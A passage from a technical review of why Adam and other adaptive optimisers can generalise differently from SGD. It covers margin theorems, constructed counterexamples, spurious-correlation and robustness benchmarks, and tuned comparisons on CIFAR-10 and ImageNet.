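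Batch size also affects which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) examines Adam on linear classifiers with one training example per step. Adam then averages the squares of individual examples' gradients, which is different from squaring their average. On some constructed datasets, this version provably converges to the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. On others, it reaches the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin. In general, it maximises a margin whose measure of size depends on the data. Signum reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin at any batch size. Most networks are trained on small batches, so we cannot assume that they reach the solution the full-batch theorem predicts.

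### Why earlier theorems found an ℓ2 margin for Adam

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They prove that RMSProp and a version of Adam without momentum favour a large ℓ2 margin, again in the sense of first-order conditions. Their analysis keeps ε fixed and positive and lets training continue forever, so the squared-gradient average eventually becomes negligible beside ε and the updates turn into those of gradient descent. The same group's work on momentum reaches a similar result for linear classifiers.

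AdaGrad is an exception in their analysis. On separable data, its sum of squared gradients approaches a finite value that differs from parameter to parameter. AdaGrad therefore maximises a weighted ℓ2 margin, and the weighting depends on where training started and which path it took.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ theorems for Adam are compatible because one keeps ε positive while the other sets it to zero. Which one better describes a real run depends on how long the run lasts. Fan and Szepesvári estimate the times for full-batch Adam on linear classifiers with a small positive ε. With a learning rate of $t^{-1/2}$, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$, when the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞ margin. The number of further steps needed to reach a given ℓ2 margin, one that no ℓ∞ solution has, grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing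 ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore roughly quadruples the first number of steps but multiplies the second by some power of 10,000.

The second wait is long because the weights have already grown large. Turning a long weight vector by a given angle requires moving it a distance comparable to its length. After the switch, the distance covered grows only as the logarithm of the summed learning rates. If the learning rate decays as $1/t$, that sum grows only as $\log t$, and the second wait becomes exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

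In Fan and Szepesvári's experiments on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features, the updates at the smallest ε (10⁻¹¹) eventually differed from pure gradient steps by only 6%. Yet 83% of the gap in ℓ2 margin between the ℓ∞ solution and the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin remained. This slow movement towards the ℓ2 solution also explains why Zhang and colleagues still saw an ℓ∞ solution after a million steps at the default ε. For runs of ordinary length, the theorems that set ε to zero are probably the better guide, even though the ℓ2 theorems are correct about the limit.

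### Constant learning rates and the path of training

The ℓ∞ theorems require a decaying learning rate. *Watch Your Step*, by Gronich and Vardi, shows that this requirement affects which solution Adam reaches. The results below are for a three-layer network with ε set to zero.

| Learning rate | Growth of $-\log\mathcal{L}$ | Solution favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Decays faster than $t^{-2/3}$ | Slower than linear | Large ℓ∞ margin |
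| Decays between $t^{-2/3}$ and $t^{-1/6}$ | $c_2t/2$ | Large ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
| Decays more slowly than $t^{-1/6}$, or is constant | $c_2t/2$ | Depends on the path of training |

The last row follows from the limit on how fast $v_t$ can shrink. The loss falls almost as fast as the divisor, so recent gradients add little to the average. In a three-layer network with a constant learning rate, the squared gradient at step $t$ adds at most order $t^{-4/3}$ relative to the shrinking average. The sum of these additions is finite, so gradients from early in training keep a permanent share of the average, and the ratios between the divisors of different weights settle at fixed values.

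From that point, Adam is gradient descent with momentum and a fixed relative learning rate for each weight. It favours a large weighted ℓ2 margin, much as AdaGrad does, and the early gradients determine the weighting. Two runs on the same data can therefore approach different solutions if their initial weights differ.

Gronich and Vardi prove that no single regulariser describes all these outcomes. For linear networks with one unit per layer, only a constant function of the weights can serve as the hidden penalty for every dataset and starting point, and a constant penalty favours no solution over another. For wider linear networks, they rule out every non-constant convex penalty, including all squared norms.

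They also demonstrated the effect with a two-layer network of this kind and a slowly increasing learning rate. They trained it on two examples from 142 starting points, for 600,000 steps per run, and the final directions varied widely. With a constant learning rate, a two-layer network is exactly on the boundary between the last two rows, and the conditional ℓ∞ result still applies.

In the three-layer MNIST runs, the fastest-decaying learning rate gave the largest ℓ∞ margin and the constant rate one of the smallest. Gronich and Vardi repeated the comparison with biases, ordinary starting weights and both values of ε. For most of training, ε made little difference. Late in the runs with ε at 10⁻⁸, the ℓ2 margin rose, and the ℓ∞ margin fell when the learning rate decayed as $t^{-0.5}$ or faster. Even so, the schedules stayed in the same order by ℓ∞ margin until the end.

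These schedules follow a power of $t$ forever, while many practical schedules reach zero after a planned number of steps. The theorems do not establish which solution Adam tends towards under schedules that reach zero, but they make it unsafe to assume that Adam always maximises the ℓ∞ margin.

### Does a different margin mean more test errors?

Unlike growth in confidence, a change in the boundary between the classes can add or remove test errors.

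There is some reason to expect larger margins to help generalisation. Wang and colleagues cite bounds on the test error of deep networks that improve as a normalised margin grows, and a large empirical study in which this margin correlated with generalisation across optimisers. They also trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with several optimisers. All reached 100% training accuracy, but AdaGrad ended with the smallest ℓ2 margin and the lowest test accuracy.

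This is weak evidence about Adam. Wang and colleagues used one dataset and the default learning rates, and AdaGrad's steps also shrink throughout training, which could lower its accuracy for other reasons. A link between ℓ2 margins and accuracy also doesn't show that an ℓ∞ solution is worse. An ℓ∞ solution has a smaller ℓ2 margin but a larger ℓ∞ margin, and which solution is better depends on how the labels relate to the features.

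The experiments that separate the two solutions most clearly do not show which generalises better. Zhang and colleagues assigned labels at random, so no classifier could have predicted new labels better than chance. Gronich and Vardi compared the optimisers' margins, not their test errors. Fan and Szepesvári conclude that the slow turn from the ℓ∞ to the ℓ2 solution can improve or worsen generalisation, depending on the data, even though the classifier makes no training errors during the turn. On some constructed datasets, Adam's bias towards one solution clearly harms generalisation.

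## Constructed datasets: when Adam learns the wrong features and when it learns better ones

Wilson and colleagues built one of these datasets to show how different the solutions found by SGD and Adam can be. It has two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a linear model learns to output the label by minimising the squared error. With this loss, the weights settle at finite values, so growing confidence doesn't affect the result.

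The first feature of every example equals its label and is the only feature that helps to classify new examples. The next two features are always 1. Each remaining feature is 1 for a single training example and 0 for the rest. A positive example has one of these unique features, and a negative example has five.

With 6 positive and 4 negative training examples, there are 29 features. Any new example has unique features, but their weights are still zero because they never occurred in training, so its score depends only on the first three features.

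### Two solutions with zero training loss

Under SGD, each update is a multiple of the features of the examples in the batch. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a weighted sum of the training examples, with or without momentum. Only one zero-loss solution has this form, and it is also the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If $X$ holds one training example per row and $y$ holds the labels, it is

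$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

By symmetry, every positive example has the same coefficient $\alpha_+$ in this sum, and every negative example has the same coefficient $\alpha_-$. Zero loss then requires

$$19\alpha_+ + 4\alpha_- = 1, \qquad 6\alpha_+ + 17\alpha_- = -1$$

which gives $\alpha_+ = 21/299$ and $\alpha_- = -25/299$. The formula that Wilson and colleagues printed omits the minus sign and also has wrong constants. Even with the sign restored, it would give the negative training examples a score of −1.19 instead of −1. Khoury (2019), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, corrects the formula, and the conclusion stays the same.

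Adam starts in a different direction. At zero weights, the gradient is $-X^\top y$, and the entries of $X^\top y$ are 10 for the first feature, 2 for each constant feature and ±1 for the unique ones. Adam's first step changes every weight by the learning rate, regardless of these sizes, in the direction $\text{sign}(X^\top y)$.

A positive training example now scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 times the learning rate, and a negative one scores −1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = −4 times the learning rate. Every output has moved the same fraction of the way to its target, so the remaining errors are proportional to the labels, and the next gradient is again a multiple of $X^\top y$.

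This repeats at every step because the weights all receive the same sequence of gradients, scaled by 10, 2 or 1, and Adam cancels the scale by dividing by the recent gradient size. All 29 weights therefore stay equal in size, and the loss reaches zero when that size is 1/4. Wilson and colleagues prove that AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge to a multiple of $\text{sign}(X^\top y)$ whenever such a multiple fits the training data exactly.

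| | SGD | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a positive example's unique feature | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a negative example's unique features | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Scores of training examples | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Score of a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Score of a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |

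The adaptive solution classifies every new example as positive. On a new negative example, the two constant features outweigh the label feature. The solution classifies the negative training examples correctly only because each has five unique features, which new examples lack. If 40% of new examples are negative, the test error is 40% for the adaptive methods and zero for SGD. The mean squared error on new examples is 0.66 for the adaptive methods and 0.07 for SGD. The adaptive methods' test error approaches 50% as the share of negative examples approaches half.

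### Objections to the linear example

The proof sets ε to zero and computes each gradient on the full training set. Leaving out ε matters little at its default value, because the gradient for a unique feature equals the error on its training example. This means ε becomes important only when the training errors are near 10⁻⁸ and the weights have almost stopped moving. But a much larger ε would turn Adam into gradient descent with momentum and remove the failure.

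The dataset is also unusually convenient for the proof, because Wilson and colleagues gave each negative example five unique features so that equal-sized weights would fit every label. If each negative example had only one unique feature, the sign vector would give it a score of zero, and the proof would not apply. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the dataset to show extreme behaviour, but they argue that real data often have the same main properties, with a few frequent features that support a good predictor and many rare features that look useful only because each one identifies a particular training example.

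A different objection, from *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021), is that the linear example cannot explain why Adam might do worse in networks that people train with weight decay. In a linear model, adding even a tiny penalty on the squared weights leaves the loss with a single minimum. Adam and gradient descent then reach the same solution if they converge, and the difference in test error disappears.

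### Adam fits noise in an image-like model

Zou and colleagues constructed a nonlinear case in which weight decay does not help. Each input has two patches, like two regions of an image, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers:

- The feature patch has the label, 1 or −1, as its first entry and zeros elsewhere.
- The noise patch has random Gaussian values at $s$ randomly chosen positions. Its first entry is $-\alpha y$, a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign.

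The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to both patches. It raises the positive part of each filter's response to a power of at least 3 and sums the results for each class. The noise is sparse enough that, with high probability, no two training examples have noise at the same position.

Zou and colleagues prove that full-batch Adam and gradient descent both reach zero training error on these data, but that test error approaches zero under gradient descent and is at least about one half under Adam. The result holds for any positive weight decay up to roughly the strength that would prevent the network from learning at all.

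The difference begins early in training, when Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. The feature occupies a single position, so one step raises a filter's response to it by at most $\eta$. The noise occupies $s$ positions, so one step can raise the response to it by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute noise values. With 100 positions and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this increase is about $8\eta$, so Adam fits the noise faster than the feature.

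Gradient descent takes larger steps where the input values are larger, so the response to a patch grows with the sum of its squared values. This sum is 1 for the feature patch and slightly less for the noise patch. The feature also receives gradients from many examples, while each noise pattern receives them from only one. Because the network raises responses to a power, a small lead grows quickly, and gradient descent learns the feature before it fits much noise.

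Once the filters trained with Adam respond strongly to the noise patches, the gradient from the faint reversed copies of the feature outweighs the gradient from the real feature, and the feature's weight changes sign. On a new image, the memorised noise is useless and the feature no longer points to the correct class. Weight decay matters only later, when the training gradients are small. It can then shrink the weights, but it cannot replace the noise with the feature.

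In a simulation with 200 training examples and 1,000 positions per patch, both optimisers reached zero training error, but test error was 88.4% under Adam and zero under gradient descent. Random guessing would give 50%, so Adam's result is consistent with a feature weight of the wrong sign. The simulation does not satisfy the theorem's sparsity assumption, because each position has noise in about 20 of the 200 examples. This suggests that Adam can fail even when noise patterns overlap.

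The evidence from real images is weaker. Zou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, and the first-layer filters looked noisier after training with Adam than with SGD. This visual comparison covers only one architecture and does not show that the noisier filters caused more test errors.

*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies nearly the same data and network. It proves that Adam still generalises poorly when each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, but that its test error approaches zero when batches are small enough. This requires at least on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ batches per epoch. AdamW shows the same contrast, with a larger weight decay.

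This happens because every batch contains the feature, while each example's noise appears only once per epoch. Between these appearances, the gradient for the noise positions is only the weight-decay term. Adam normalises this term too, so even a tiny penalty produces steps of ordinary size towards zero. The network therefore keeps forgetting the noise while learning the feature.

Tang and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 at different batch sizes. With both Adam and AdamW, test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. This fits the theory. However, they tried only three learning rates, none above 0.0005, so overly small steps may also have raised the error at large batch sizes. They note that some modern image networks do well with large batches, which their theory does not explain.

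### Data on which Adam learns a better boundary

The same equal-sized steps can also improve a classifier. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two classes of points in a plane. In one setting, the negative class forms a cluster around (−0.375, 0), and the positive class forms two clusters around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates most of the points, but the second adds information because points far from the horizontal axis are more likely to be positive.

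The best boundary is therefore bent, close to the rule that a point is positive when $2x_1 + |x_2| > 0$. A straight vertical boundary, which classifies a point as positive when $x_1 > 0$, is simpler but slightly less accurate. For instance, the point (−0.05, 0.3) lies much closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one, but only the bent boundary classifies it as positive.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps finds the vertical boundary. When a hidden unit raises the score for the positive class and responds to both positive clusters, the clusters push its second weight in opposite directions and largely cancel out. The small remainder has little effect under gradient descent, so the unit's weight vector turns towards the horizontal axis.

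Sign descent, which is Adam with β1 and β2 set to zero, enlarges that remainder to a full step. Some units then point towards (1, 1) and others towards (1, −1), which produces a bent boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues show that for suitable cluster positions and spreads, a bent boundary of this kind, $3x_1 + |x_2| > 0$, has lower test error than the vertical one.

The theorems assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a loss that is linear in the margin. Vasudeva and colleagues also ran experiments with 5,000 training points, cross-entropy loss and Adam with β1 = β2 = 0.9999. The boundaries had the same shapes as in the theory, but Adam's advantage in test accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points, or 0.6 when the clusters were closer together. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than in full-batch training, though still more bent than SGD's. Small batches made Adam more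 like SGD here too, but this time the change moved its boundary away from the best one.

### Which property of the data decides the result

In all these examples, Adam gives more weight than gradient descent to features with small gradients. A feature's gradient can be small because the feature is rare, because its values are small, or because the gradients from different examples partly cancel. Whether the extra weight helps depends on whether these features have the same relationship to the label in new data.

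A calculation with one training example shows that this can't be determined from the training data alone. Suppose a positive example has one strong feature with value 2 and three weak features with value 1, and a linear model must output 1 for it. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent converges to (2, 1, 1, 1)/7, while Adam with ε = 0 converges to 1/5 for every weight. The table shows how each solution scores two new positive examples.

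| New positive example | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature reversed: (−2, 1, 1, 1) | −0.14, wrong | 0.20, correct |
| Weak features reversed: (2, −1, −1, −1) | 0.14, correct | −0.20, wrong |

Adam does better than gradient descent when the strong feature is a coincidence of the training set and the weak ones are reliable, and worse when the weak features are the coincidence. In Wilson's and Zou's datasets, example-specific noise produces gradients that are small or spread over many weights, while in Vasudeva's dataset useful information produces them.

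### Six benchmarks with misleading features

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds for most training examples but doesn't define the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background and still fail on landbirds shown against water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature for which the model is least accurate.

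Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on four established benchmarks of this kind, including CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the model predicts hair colour, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, it judges whether a comment is toxic, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks and tuned the learning rate, momentum settings and weight decay for each optimiser.

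| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4% | 76.0% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 77.2% | 93.7% | 90.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| CivilComments | 62.9% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% |

Adam has the higher worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but its average accuracy is lower on CelebA and CivilComments. The Waterbirds difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and Adam's CelebA result has a standard deviation of 8 points. The best values of β1 and β2 were 0.5 or nearly zero, well below the defaults. These settings bring Adam closer to the sign descent in the theorems, so the results are weaker evidence about Adam with its usual settings.

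A second comparison used smaller batches and Adam's default momentum settings. Adam's worst-group advantage fell to 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, but it grew to 13 points on MultiNLI and 26 on CivilComments. But SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments also fell, from 87% with large batches to 73%. Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD in this comparison, so poor tuning probably explains part of the difference.

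In the other two benchmarks, the misleading feature is designed to be easy to learn. Each image in one of them combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determines the label, but the digit matches the label in 95% of training images. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% under SGD and 14% under Adam, so both networks relied mostly on the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer on balanced data, and worst-group accuracy rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. The Adam network had therefore learned more about the vehicles than its original predictions showed.

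The last benchmark uses strings of 50 binary values, in which a complicated rule on eight values determines the label and one other value usually matches the label. Adam reached a test accuracy of 98% and SGD reached 90%. Vasudeva and colleagues also measured how well a retrained last layer could recover the complicated rule, and found a correlation of 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD.

These results support the idea that Adam learns more of the features that SGD neglects, but they do not show that Adam generalises better overall. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

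### Sensitivity to changes in the input

Features with small gradients can also make a classifier fragile, even when its test accuracy is unaffected. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. Test accuracy was similar across the three optimisers, but when the researchers added random noise to the test images, or small changes designed to cause errors, the SGD networks were more accurate on every dataset.

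*Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (2024), their summary for the Canadian AI research organisation the Vector Institute, gives the accuracy averaged over these perturbations. SGD's advantage over Adam ranged from 3.5 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, to 16 points on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56% for SGD and 45% for Adam.

Ma and colleagues trace the difference to patterns in the images that carry little information about the class. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies that describe broad areas of light and dark to high frequencies that describe fine checkerboards. The researchers removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies. Networks trained on the filtered images still classified the original test images accurately,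 so most of the removed patterns were irrelevant to the task.

Next, they divided the frequencies into ten bands and added equally strong noise to one band of the test images at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimisers. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on the SGD networks quickly fell to almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks remained highly vulnerable to noise in some of the higher bands.

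A linear model shows how sign steps can create this sensitivity. Suppose the images have three pixels and the training data never contain the high-frequency pattern (1, −2, 1). The gradient then has no component along that pattern, so gradient descent doesn't change the model's response to it. For example, the gradient could be (3, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The sign of this gradient is (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so one sign step does change the model's response.

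This response has no effect on ordinary test images, which also lack the pattern, but it matters once noise adds it. Ma and colleagues show that if a linear model already predicts perfectly, its expected loss under the worst perturbation of length $\delta$ is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

Any weight on irrelevant patterns raises the worst-case loss. In the three-dimensional version of the problem, sign descent ends with a higher worst-case loss than gradient descent.

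For deep networks, they compared upper bounds on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. SGD had the smallest bound on all seven datasets, which agrees with the linear analysis. But the bounds do not predict how much the optimizers differ in accuracy under perturbation. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for SGD and Adam were 40.4 and 41.9, only 4% apart, while this accuracy differed by ten percentage points.

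Khoury found the same kind of fragility in Wilson's dataset. With 6 positive and 4 negative training examples, a change of length 0.56 is enough to move a new positive example across the adaptive solution's boundary, compared with 1.07 for SGD's. With a hundred times as many examples, SGD's distance stays close to 1, but the adaptive solution's falls to 0.06 because it spreads equal weights over a larger number of useless features.

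His results on real images are less clear. He chose each optimiser's settings for robustness and averaged accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. With ordinary training on MNIST, SGD was best against perturbations limited in total length, with an average accuracy of 0.49 against 0.43 for Adam. RMSProp was best when the change to each pixel was limited, with 0.33 against 0.22 for SGD. On CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum was best against perturbations limited per pixel and worst against those limited in length. The advantage that Ma and colleagues measured may therefore depend partly on choosing each network for its accuracy on clean images.

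## VGG on CIFAR-10: the 2017 comparison, its re-run with wider tuning, and results since

Datasets can be constructed to make Adam's disadvantage almost arbitrarily large. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues also measured it on an ordinary task, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They used a VGG network, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared SGD, SGD with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, running each from five random starting points.

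The 2017 comparison tuned the initial learning rate and its decay for each optimiser and left the other settings at their defaults. The best initial rate was 0.5 for SGD, from a grid between 0.01 and 2, and 0.0003 for Adam, from a grid between 0.00005 and 0.005. CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set, so the comparison used the settings with the lowest final training loss.

SGD reached a test error of 7.65%. RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods, reached 9.60%, or 195 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.2 percentage points for both, so lucky starting weights cannot explain the difference.

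### Training errors in the same runs

Early in training, the adaptive methods made fewer errors than SGD on both training and test images. From epoch 50, SGD with or without momentum made fewer test errors, although the adaptive methods still made fewer training errors. By epoch 100, both forms of SGD also made fewer training errors.

By the end of training, the adaptive methods had also fitted the training images less well, which often increases test error by itself, so the final difference is not purely one of generalisation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.95 points came from this poorer fit. Only the results between epochs 50 and 100 match the usual description of Adam, with better training results and worse test results.

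Wilson and colleagues tried to get the adaptive methods past their plateau. A larger learning rate helped in the first 50 epochs but made the later plateau worse, and none of the stepwise decay schemes they tried removed it.

The language experiments in the 2017 comparison come closer to showing low training loss with high test loss. One of them trained a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, as a language model. Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity on held-out sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so Adam also had the highest held-out loss.

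With a second parser, Adam reached its best held-out score, 91.11, after 6 epochs and kept improving on the training set long afterwards. SGD needed 18 epochs to reach the same score and peaked at 91.24 in epoch 31. Adam's training results were a poor guide to its held-out results, but its best score was only 0.13 below SGD's. The CIFAR-10 experiment compares only errors, so it doesn't show whether the test loss rose.

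### The re-run

Choi and colleagues repeated the VGG experiment in 2019 with the code Wilson and colleagues had released. They first tuned only the learning rate, halving it every 25 epochs as in the original. RMSProp and Adam again had higher test errors than SGD.

They then kept that schedule but also tuned the momentum setting of SGD with momentum and the ε of RMSProp and Adam. All four optimisers reached almost the same test error. They selected settings by validation error instead of training loss and report that this choice did not affect the outcome.

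In a further test, they used their own code, left momentum, β1, β2 and ε at their 2017 values, and tuned only the learning rate and its schedule. The learning rate fell linearly to between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of its initial value, and the decay lasted for between half and all of the training run. The test errors were again equal within the error bars. When they also tuned the remaining settings, including the penalty on the squared weights, every optimiser improved, but still no difference appeared between them.

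The test with the new schedule is more informative about Adam, because Adam kept its small default ε and so remained fully adaptive. The two schedules differ most in the middle of training. In a 250-epoch run, halving the learning rate every 25 epochs leaves 3% of the initial rate at epoch 125, while linear decay over the whole run leaves about half. Adam may therefore have plateaued in 2017 because its learning rate shrank too early. But Choi and colleagues did not run the old schedule in their own code, so other differences between the two programs could also have contributed.

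### How Adam imitates momentum

Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect these results. In their terms, one optimiser includes another if its settings can be chosen to match the other's steps as closely as desired. SGD with momentum includes plain SGD because setting the momentum $\gamma$ to zero reduces it to plain SGD. Adam includes SGD with momentum because it can approximate the same steps when ε is very large.

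As the first section showed, Adam then takes the steps of SGD with momentum, with a learning rate $(1-\beta_1)/\varepsilon$ times Adam's. Adam can therefore copy a given momentum run by using $\beta_1 = \gamma$ and the run's learning rate multiplied by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, with smaller learning rates in the first steps to cancel Adam's bias correction.

For example, the best setting for SGD with momentum in the 2017 comparison was a learning rate of 0.5 and a momentum of 0.9. Adam reproduces this setting if ε is one million and the learning rate rises quickly to five million.

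So if a search covers all of Adam's settings, the best Adam setting cannot do worse than the best momentum setting. This is true for any data or network, whether one tunes for training loss, test loss or test error. But finding the good settings may take an unrealistic amount of computing. For the VGG network, Choi and colleagues needed 24 trials per optimiser in a wide search and 16 in a narrower one.

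### What a huge ε means for the comparison

After the wide search, Choi and colleagues narrowed Adam's ε on this network to between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰. Gradients are tiny compared with these values, so this version of Adam is effectively SGD with momentum. The re-run with a tuned ε therefore shows that Adam can match SGD when its steps are effectively no longer adaptive, which is consistent with the finding that adaptive steps did worse under the 2017 schedule. Choi and colleagues treat Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as different optimisers, and on that reading the two papers agree.

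The search was also weighted towards large values of ε. It sampled ε on a log scale from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the ratio of the learning rate to ε from 0.01 to 10,000. Half of these settings have an ε above 1, where Adam is hardly adaptive. By a rough calculation, only about 4% of them, or about one of the 24 trials, combine an ε below 10⁻⁵ with a learning rate within a factor of ten of 0.0003, the best value in 2017. Adam's default settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, give a ratio of 100,000, which is outside the range searched. The search is therefore good evidence that a huge ε works on this network, but weak evidence that smaller values work less well.

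The final ranges for Adam's ε differed greatly between tasks:

| Network and data | Final search range for ε |
|---|---|
| Transformer, LM1B (news text) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻³ to 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10⁻² to 100 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ |

All of these ranges are above the default of 10⁻⁸. The lowest is for the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and Adam clearly beat SGD with momentum on that task.

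Optimisers that perform equally well after tuning can still differ at their default settings. Wilson and colleagues found that tuning Adam's learning rate and its decay improved on the defaults in all four of their tasks, so someone who trains once with the defaults should expect a larger disadvantage than they reported. Tuning four settings also takes more training runs than tuning one. Choi and colleagues recommend tuning all of Adam's settings when tens of runs or more are possible, and argue that researchers who fix ε at 10⁻⁸ should have to justify it.

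### Early remedies: SWATS and Padam

Raising ε is one way to move from Adam towards SGD, and researchers soon proposed others. *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD* (Keskar and Socher, 2017) introduced SWATS, which starts with Adam for its fast early progress and switches to SGD later.

*Closing the Generalization Gap of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Training Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces Padam, which weakens Adam's division instead. Adam divides each step by the square root of $v_t$, its average of squared gradients, while Padam divides by $v_t^{\,p}$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 1/2. At $p = 1/2$ the division matches Adam's, and at $p = 0$ it disappears, leaving SGD with momentum.

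*Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects older results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In one earlier paper, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 89.5% of images with Padam, 89.4% with SGD, 88.5% with AdamW and 85.6% with Adam. Adam's ordinary accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, is 63.8% in that paper and 66.5% in another. This difference of almost three points, with the same optimiser and architecture, is as large as many of the differences between optimisers.

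### Comparisons from 2026

Three recent papers compare the optimisers on image classifiers while testing newer methods. All three tune their baselines, but in different ways.

In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Zhang and Lin (2026) trained a small convolutional network with two million weights for 50 epochs to compare AdamW, SGD with momentum and Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of a weight matrix's update across directions. They chose settings using 5,000 held-out training images, retrained on the full training set and averaged the test results over 20 new random seeds.

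Yao and colleagues trained three larger networks (a VGG, a ResNet and a DenseNet) for 200 epochs, with three seeds each. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They report the best test accuracy each run reached at any point, not the accuracy at the end.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, for 100 and 300 epochs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The comparison below uses ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to the validation images.

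| Study | Data and network | Tuning | SGD | Adam or AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lin | CIFAR-10, small CNN | SGD: 60 settings; AdamW: 4 | 92.37% | 92.37% | 93.88% |
| Zhang and Lin | CIFAR-100, small CNN | As above | 68.80% | 68.93% | 72.12% |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Learning rates from 0.001 to 10; for AdamW also β1 and weight decay | 89.83% | 88.59% | – |
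| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | As above | 94.62% | 94.42% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | As above | 94.52% | 94.61% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, VGG11 | As above | 63.48% | 58.09% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | As above | 76.88% | 72.74% | – |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | As above | 78.77% | 74.96% | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | Learning rate and schedule for each optimiser | Second | Third | First |
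| Ruan and colleagues | ImageNet-C, small vision transformer | As above | Third | Second | First |

Zhang and Lin found that AdamW and SGD tied on CIFAR-10, although they tried 15 times as many settings for SGD. The tie is only approximate. SGD did best at the highest learning rate and momentum in its grid on both datasets, and AdamW did best at its highest learning rate on CIFAR-100, so wider grids might have improved either optimizer's results.

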